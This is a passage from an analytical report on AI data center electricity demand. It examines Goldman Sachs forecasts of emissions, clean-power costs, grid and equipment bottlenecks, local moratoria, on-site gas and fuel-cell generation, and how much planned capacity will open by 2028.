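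The estimate relies on power purchase agreements, which are multi-year contracts to buy electricity. These contracts let developers finance new plants. The analysts expected technology companies to sign agreements for 20–30 GW of renewables a year, enough to cover about 30% of data centers' electricity use in 2028–30. Without these agreements, emissions would rise 150%. Renewables already on the grid supply another 10% of the electricity in Goldman's model, and gas and other thermal plants supply the remaining 60% or so.

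Goldman Sachs' *Is nuclear energy the answer to AI data centers' power consumption* applies the 60% to the 650 TWh growth in demand, which gives 390 TWh and implies emissions of about 0.55 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.39 tons, judging by the effect of a carbon price in Goldman's later cost estimates. The forecast therefore seems to include less efficient gas plants and some coal, which is reasonable for a worldwide average.

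Singer's team valued the damage from the extra emissions at $190 a ton, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate. This comes to about $41 billion for 2030 alone. The $125–140 billion in the report is the present value of the damage from emissions growth over 2024–30, discounted at investors' rates of 7–10% a year. The agency used a rate of about 2% to reach $190, and applying it throughout would give a higher total. The total also excludes emissions after 2030, although the data centers and power plants will keep running.

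Offsetting the increase would take about 50 GW of nuclear capacity running 95% of the time, in addition to the renewable contracts. The team's November 2024 report gives a larger number, 85–90 GW, because it estimates the nuclear capacity that could supply all the growth in demand. Goldman expected only 5 GW of new nuclear capacity for data centers by 2030.

The estimate of 215–220 million tons stayed in use after Goldman replaced the forecast behind it. RCR Wireless' *Power demand by DCs to surge 165% by 2030* repeats it alongside the 2025 demand figure. If emissions per unit of new demand stayed the same, the 905 TWh increase in Goldman's February 2026 forecast would produce about 300 million tons. The increase in September's forecast would produce about 410 million tons, or 1.1% of energy emissions.

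Goldman's September forecast for the 2030 fuel mix is still about 60% gas and 40% renewables with storage. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, also projects that gas will supply most of the added US power under current policies. Companies' clean energy commitments would shift investment towards low-carbon plants and storage.

### Whether renewable contracts cancel a data center's emissions

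A company that signs a renewable contract may still use electricity from other sources. Suppose a data center draws 100 MW all year. A 400 MW solar farm with a 25% capacity factor produces the same amount of electricity over the year, so the owner can report that the data center runs entirely on renewable energy. At night, the data center still draws 100 MW from the grid, often from gas plants.

Supporters of yearly accounting argue that the solar farm's midday surplus lets gas plants elsewhere shut down, which helps the climate whatever the hour. This is true if the surplus displaces fossil fuel, but in a region with plenty of solar power it may displace other solar farms instead. Researchers in Jesse Jenkins's group at Princeton University modelled yearly matching and found that it did little to reduce long-run emissions, largely because the contracts paid for projects that developers would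 have built anyway. Hourly matching reduced emissions more but was more expensive.

Rangan and colleagues raise the same question of additionality, whether a contract adds clean power that would not otherwise exist. They compare Amazon's purchase from an operating nuclear plant owned by Talen Energy with Microsoft's contract to restart a closed reactor at Three Mile Island. Only Microsoft's contract adds clean electricity to the grid, though the two deals might look similar in a company's accounts.

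The emissions companies report depend heavily on whether they count their energy contracts. In fiscal 2023, Microsoft's purchased electricity caused about 8.1 million tons of emissions based on the grids it used, but 0.4 million after counting its contracts. Google reported that its data centers' energy emissions fell 12% in 2024 while their electricity use rose 27%, again after counting contracts. Singer's forecast also subtracts contracted renewables, so the power plants serving data centers could emit more than forecast. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) describes a growing number of gas deals that make the companies' climate goals harder to meet.

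### The cost of clean power at all hours

In November 2024, Rangan and colleagues compared the costs of powering a US data center around the clock. They used levelized cost, which spreads the cost of building and running a plant over all the electricity it produces.

| Source of power | Cost per megawatt-hour | Emissions cut compared with combined-cycle gas |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas on site, with a grid connection | $52 | None |
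| On-site solar and batteries, with gas peakers or grid power | $71 | 67% |
| Solar, wind and batteries, with about 5% backup | $75–84 | 87–100% |
| Large nuclear plant | $77 on site, $107 elsewhere | 100% |
| Small modular reactor | $95 on site, $125 elsewhere | 100% |

Wind and solar power cost only $25–26 if the buyer can use the power whenever it is generated and needs no new transmission. Batteries, backup plants and power lines account for the rest of the cost. The extra cost over gas, which Goldman calls the "Green Reliability Premium", ranges from $19 to $72 and averages $39. A carbon price of $100 a ton would raise the cost of gas power to $91 and make several of the alternatives cheaper than gas.

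Goldman's cost figure for gas power looks dated. If a plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt instead of the $1,000 in Goldman's model, and its owner needs to earn 8% a year on the extra $1,500, each megawatt-hour costs about $18 more. That would raise the cost of gas power to about $70 per megawatt-hour, the same as the cheapest alternative if nothing else changed.

Under the tax act that President Trump signed in July 2025, wind and solar projects lose their main federal credits unless they began construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power and batteries last into the 2030s. Wallstreetcn reported that in February 2026 Goldman still put the average premium at about $40 and expected it to reach $48 as the credits tapered off.

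Goldman thought hyperscalers could afford the premium. In 2024 Rangan and colleagues estimated that it would take about 4% of the largest companies' 2026 EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) and lower their cash return on investment from 32% to 31%. In February 2026 Goldman applied the premium to all 905 TWh of new demand and calculated a cost of $37–43 billion, or 3.4–4.0% of expected 2027 EBITDA.

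EBITDA overstates the cash available to companies that spend this heavily on servers and buildings, because it excludes those costs. Goldman expected hyperscalers to put 83% of their 2027 operating cash flow into capital investment and research, and it has since raised its forecast of their capital spending that year by $500 billion. The premium is still small relative to those budgets, but it would take a much larger share of the cash left over.

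## Testing whether the power can be delivered in time

A data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs, but the power plants and lines that supply it usually take longer. In 2024 Brian Janous warned that this gap could hold back AI. Events up to late 2026 support much of his warning, although data centers are finding more ways to bypass the grid than he expected.

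### Janous's argument

Janous was Microsoft's vice president of energy before he co-founded Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which helps utilities find new grid capacity. His company therefore benefits if people believe capacity is scarce. Goldman Sachs published the interview on 25 June 2024 in issue 129 of Top of Mind, with a notice that his views are not necessarily the bank's.

He began by comparing how quickly AI and the grid develop. He said six months passed between the release of ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and the much better GPT-4, though the gap was less than four months. Power infrastructure takes years. Projects were waiting 40–70 months to connect to the grid, and the capacity in that queue had grown nearly 30% in a year. Suppliers were also taking much longer to deliver transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and switchgear, which controls and protects circuits.

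Janous thought 2% yearly growth in grid capacity was a reasonable forecast. The US system handles about 800 GW at peak, so he expected utilities to need well over 100 GW more. He didn't say by when, and the date matters a lot, since growth of 2% a year adds 83 GW in five years and 175 GW in ten. Some places would need much faster growth, such as Northern Virginia, which might have to double its grid capacity within a decade.

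He thought technology companies couldn't solve the problem by spending more, because they need the same permits and suppliers as utilities. If they generated their own power, they would have to use natural gas, and the pipelines have bottlenecks too. He ruled out new nuclear plants within ten years. He said the only way to increase the power supply this decade was to expand the country's grid.

He also did not expect efficiency to solve the problem, since companies had already made most of the easy savings by closing their own server rooms. He measured efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total electricity use divided by the electricity its servers use. Company server rooms had a PUE of 2–3, compared with about 1.3 for cloud data centers. Moving the same server load from a building at 2.5 to one at 1.3 cuts total electricity use by almost half. Janous put the average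 at about 1.1 in 2024, so eliminating all cooling, lighting and other overhead would cut total use by only 9%.

That average is too low for the whole industry. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, found an average PUE of 1.56 in 2024, so 1.1 better describes the best hyperscale sites. PUE also doesn't measure how much computing a server does per unit of electricity, which has improved much more. Like Goldman's analysts, Janous expected the Jevons paradox to cancel out the savings from more efficient chips.

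Janous was more cautious about the demand utilities were reporting. American Electric Power (AEP), one of the largest US utilities, had reportedly received requests for 80–90 GW. He thought only about 15 GW was likely to be real, because many planned AI projects would never open. Even 15 GW was a lot for a company with about 23 GW of power plants.

Later requests give more reason for this caution. Particle.news' *Goldman Sees AI Data Center Boom Hitting a Power Bottleneck* reports that the Texas utility Oncor had about 186 GW of possible data center demand in its queue by October 2025. That figure, which is Oncor's and not a Goldman forecast, is more than twice the Texas grid's record peak demand. In Ohio, AEP's data center requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after regulators made new customers commit to paying for most of the power they reserved.

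Janous ended the interview with some optimism. He said utilities had begun to see data centers as a huge business opportunity, and no utility wanted to tell its governor that an employer had gone elsewhere for lack of power. In the meantime, they could get more out of existing lines by replacing the wires and adding storage. He thought America could meet the challenge, though the next decade would probably be painful.

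He doubted that AI work could pause when the grid was short of power, although data centers could use their own generators and batteries to help at peak times. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* is more hopeful about flexible demand and describes AI data centers as a possible "shock absorber" for the grid. Either kind of flexibility mainly reduces the capacity needed for the busiest hours, and the data centers still need nearly as much electricity over the year.

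### Davenport's view and the Dominion case

In April 2024, utilities told Davenport and colleagues that they had no material concerns about getting equipment for power plants or transmission lines over their five-year planning period. However, the analysts warned about long connection queues and calculated that new gas pipeline capacity announced that month would enter service no earlier than about 2028.

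By June, Davenport was calling permitting and construction time the most significant constraint. In the same Top of Mind issue as Janous, she said many developers start work on a power project five to seven years ahead. On that schedule, a plant meant to open in 2030 should already have been in development. She also expected regulators to limit how much utilities could charge, which could stop some projects from getting approval.

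Davenport and Janous largely agreed about the delays, but Davenport was more confident that utilities could manage them. Her team based some of that confidence on Dominion's experience in Northern Virginia, a data center market larger than the next five in the country combined.

In 2022 Dominion found that it lacked the transmission lines to keep adding data centers in eastern Loudoun County, known as Data Center Alley. It paused new connections there while it looked for a solution. Existing data centers kept their power, and the rest of Dominion's territory was unaffected. The company decided that two new 500-kilovolt lines would be enough, and it persuaded PJM, the regional grid operator, to speed up both.

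By early 2024 one line was under construction and the other was still in the regulatory process. Dominion's managers told investors that one line should be enough to relieve the shortage and that the pause on new connections had ended. For the longer term, PJM held the $5 billion transmission auction that Davenport later used in her cost estimate. Dominion won about half the work, which should support the region's needs through 2028.

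The case shows that a utility and a grid operator can clear a local bottleneck in about two years when both treat it as urgent. This bottleneck was fairly easy to clear, though, because Dominion needed two lines in a small area and had identified the problem before anyone lost power. Wei, who estimated data centers' effect on Virginia's electricity use, still listed transmission bottlenecks among the reasons growth there had slowed. By September 2026, Goldman considered the whole PJM region critically tight, according to 赵's report on Wallstreetcn.

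### Equipment and workers

The utilities' reassurance about equipment did not hold up. In *GS SUSTAIN* (March 2026), Singer's team lists the availability of parts and people among six factors that will shape growth in power demand. By September, Allison Nathan was summarizing the shortages as four Ts: turbines, transformers, transmission and tradespeople.

Gas turbines are the best documented of these. 张's *电网排队太久，AI数据中心转向“自发电” ，燃料电池站上C位* covers a report that Michele Della Vigna's team at Goldman published on 23 September 2026. A large gas project normally takes two to three years from order to operation, but the turbines for a combined-cycle plant now take four to seven years to arrive. The manufacturer GE Vernova has sold all its production for 2030 and more than half for 2031.

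| What a data center needs | Typical time in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The building, after permits | 18–24 months |
| Fuel cells on site | 12–24 months |
| Simple-cycle gas turbines | 18–36 months |
| Combined-cycle gas turbines | 4–7 years |
| US grid connection | 2–7 years |

A developer who orders a combined-cycle turbine today is unlikely to get it before 2030. Simple-cycle turbines, the type used in peaker plants, arrive sooner but burn more fuel for the same electricity. Their earlier delivery helps explain why Goldman expects them, along with renewables and storage, to supply much of the new power in the near term.

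US construction of high-voltage transmission lines has slowed too, from about 1,700 miles a year in 2010–14 to about 350 in 2020–23. Those figures support Janous's description of the problem, but they can't confirm his prediction because they mostly cover years before he made it.

*The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) reports Goldman's figure of roughly 2,600 GW of power plants and storage waiting to connect to the grid, more than twice what the grid already has. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published the same total for the end of 2023, so the figure doesn't show that the queue has grown since Janous spoke. The median project takes about five years from application to operation, which is within Janous's range of 40–70 months. Many projects will never open, because the queue contains speculative power plants, just as utilities' lists of new customers contain speculative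 data centers.

The labor shortage is partly a result of the decade in which US electricity demand barely grew. The industry trained too few electricians and high-pressure welders, and new ones need years of training. Ford's chief executive Jim Farley told Fortune (2026) that there would "obviously" be large shortages in the energy sector even if the data centers got built.

So far these shortages have made power harder to get but have not stopped demand from growing. Vacancy in the main US data center markets has fallen from 2–7% to 1–2%, which suggests that customers would rent more space if they could find it. Goldman expects regional shortages rather than nationwide blackouts, with the Texas grid coming under strain around 2028.

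### Local opposition

Janous feared that utilities and states would have to choose who got scarce power, and that data centers would lose because people don't see them as major employers. He pointed to Dublin, where the grid operator EirGrid had effectively banned new data centers by delaying their connections until 2028.

American data centers have met widespread refusals since then, but mostly from towns and voters. George Lee of Goldman counted more than 300 local and regional moratoria by September 2026, while few states had imposed one. Residents worried about blackouts, higher bills, water use, noise and waste heat. On 3 November, voters in ten states sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026).

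Mills reports that Goldman also counted 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed between January and October. Local opposition directly caused 76 of those cancellations and delays.

Janous was therefore right that data centers would become a target, but a shortage of power was only part of the reason. The rationing he described may still come. Goldman's commodities analysts think the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest markets may eventually have to turn some data centers away because they have too few new power plants planned.

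The number of moratoria is a poor measure of how much capacity the country will lose. A ban in a county where nobody planned to build has no effect, and a developer who faces one can often build elsewhere. Goldman expects projects to shift to places with friendlier regulators, and some towns are competing for the tax revenue and construction jobs.

A statewide pause in Texas would be much harder to avoid. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said in November that she wanted to stop issuing permits for new data centers until the state had laws to protect residents, as the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026) reported in *抵制声浪愈演愈烈？*. President Trump supports building data centers and has dismissed concerns that they will raise electricity prices.

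### Generating power on site

Because grid connections can take up to seven years, more developers plan to use behind-the-meter generation, power produced at the data center's site without passing through the public grid. Such generation is the main challenge to Janous's claim that only grid expansion would work. Goldman expects on-site gas plants to supply about 20% of US data center demand in 2030.

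张 gives higher shares from Della Vigna's report, about 28% for the United States and 25% for the world. These include fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. The American figures are consistent with each other. If demand is 108 GW, 28% of it is about 30 GW. Gas plants would deliver a little over 20 GW, and the 12 GW of fuel cells Goldman expects could supply the rest by running about 80% of the time.

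The fuel cell forecast is less certain. Goldman expects 18 GW of fuel cells worldwide by 2030, but Bloom Energy, a leading manufacturer, could deliver only about 7.7 GW by then with its planned expansion, so several other companies would have to expand too. Fuel cell power costs about $117 per megawatt-hour, roughly 45% more than power from a combined-cycle plant. Buyers pay more to get power sooner, because a data center that waits years for a grid connection earns nothing from its servers in the meantime.

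On-site generation supplied almost none of the industry's power in 2025, so these shares are still forecasts. If they prove right, Janous was wrong to say that no other solution existed this decade. He was right that a company producing its own power would have to rely on gas, and therefore on pipelines. Under these forecasts, more than 70% of the electricity would still come through the grid. Goldman's analysts see on-site plants mainly as a stopgap, because they think large customers will eventually want the grid's lower costs and greater reliability.

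### How much of the planned capacity will open

Goldman's note of 24 November 2026 is the latest evidence that construction is continuing despite these obstacles. US data center capacity and demand had risen nearly 30% since the start of the year, and another 52 GW of capacity could open in 2028, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard. *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026), published on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (中财网), adds that Goldman expected 18 GW to open in 2026 and 36% of the 2028 capacity to be in Virginia and Texas. Developers had reportedly not yet started building about half of the 2028 capacity.

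A project that hasn't started construction can still open on time. If construction takes 24 months, a developer who breaks ground by the end of 2026 can finish by the end of 2028, and one who needs 18 months can start as late as mid-2027. Either schedule leaves little time for delays from a lawsuit, a late transformer or a new moratorium.

Announced capacity is better evidence of what developers want to build than of how much electricity they will use. Developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site, so one future data center can appear in several utilities' forecasts. Historically, about 72% of the data centers due to open within the next four quarters opened on time. In May, Goldman's commodities analysts expected about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, falling to about 50% over two years.

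If all 52 GW opened and ran at the 70% of capacity that Goldman assumes, average load would eventually rise by about 36 GW. If only half opened, the increase would be 18 GW. The lower figure may be too pessimistic, because Goldman's May forecasts already allowed for delays and the 52 GW figure may too. A data center that opens in December adds very little to that year's electricity use.

Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that as much as half of the capacity planned for the year could be late. Developers can miss many of their deadlines and still add a record amount of capacity. Goldman raised its forecast of US additions in 2026 from 13.6 GW in May to 18 GW in November, more than twice the 8.5 GW that opened in 2025.

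The investor Brad Gerstner said he had a "hunch" that about 25 GW of data center capacity would open worldwide in 2027, while the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 43 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) replied in *Datacenters 2027* that just 40 campuses due to open that year already had more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction, and that most were more than half finished. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this count, but buildings under construction are stronger evidence than a hunch, and they make 25 GW look too low. The firm also suggests that the main shortage could move from power back to chips, a question that Janous considered settled in 2024.

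Goldman's latest worldwide forecast for AI data centers in 2027 is 35 GW, which falls between the two. For 2028 it expects 57 GW, according to 钛媒体's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元*, published on 4 December 2026. Only about 35 GW of the 2028 total is relatively low-risk, and the rest depends on projects that developers have yet to start. The 57 GW excludes ordinary data centers, so subtracting the American 52 GW from it would not give the capacity planned for other countries.

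Financing could also stop some of the unstarted projects. Goldman expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026, and to fund about 35% of their capital spending by borrowing. They have to pay interest on that debt even if a finished data center has no power yet. Mills points out that slower construction could help by giving demand for AI time to catch up with the spending.
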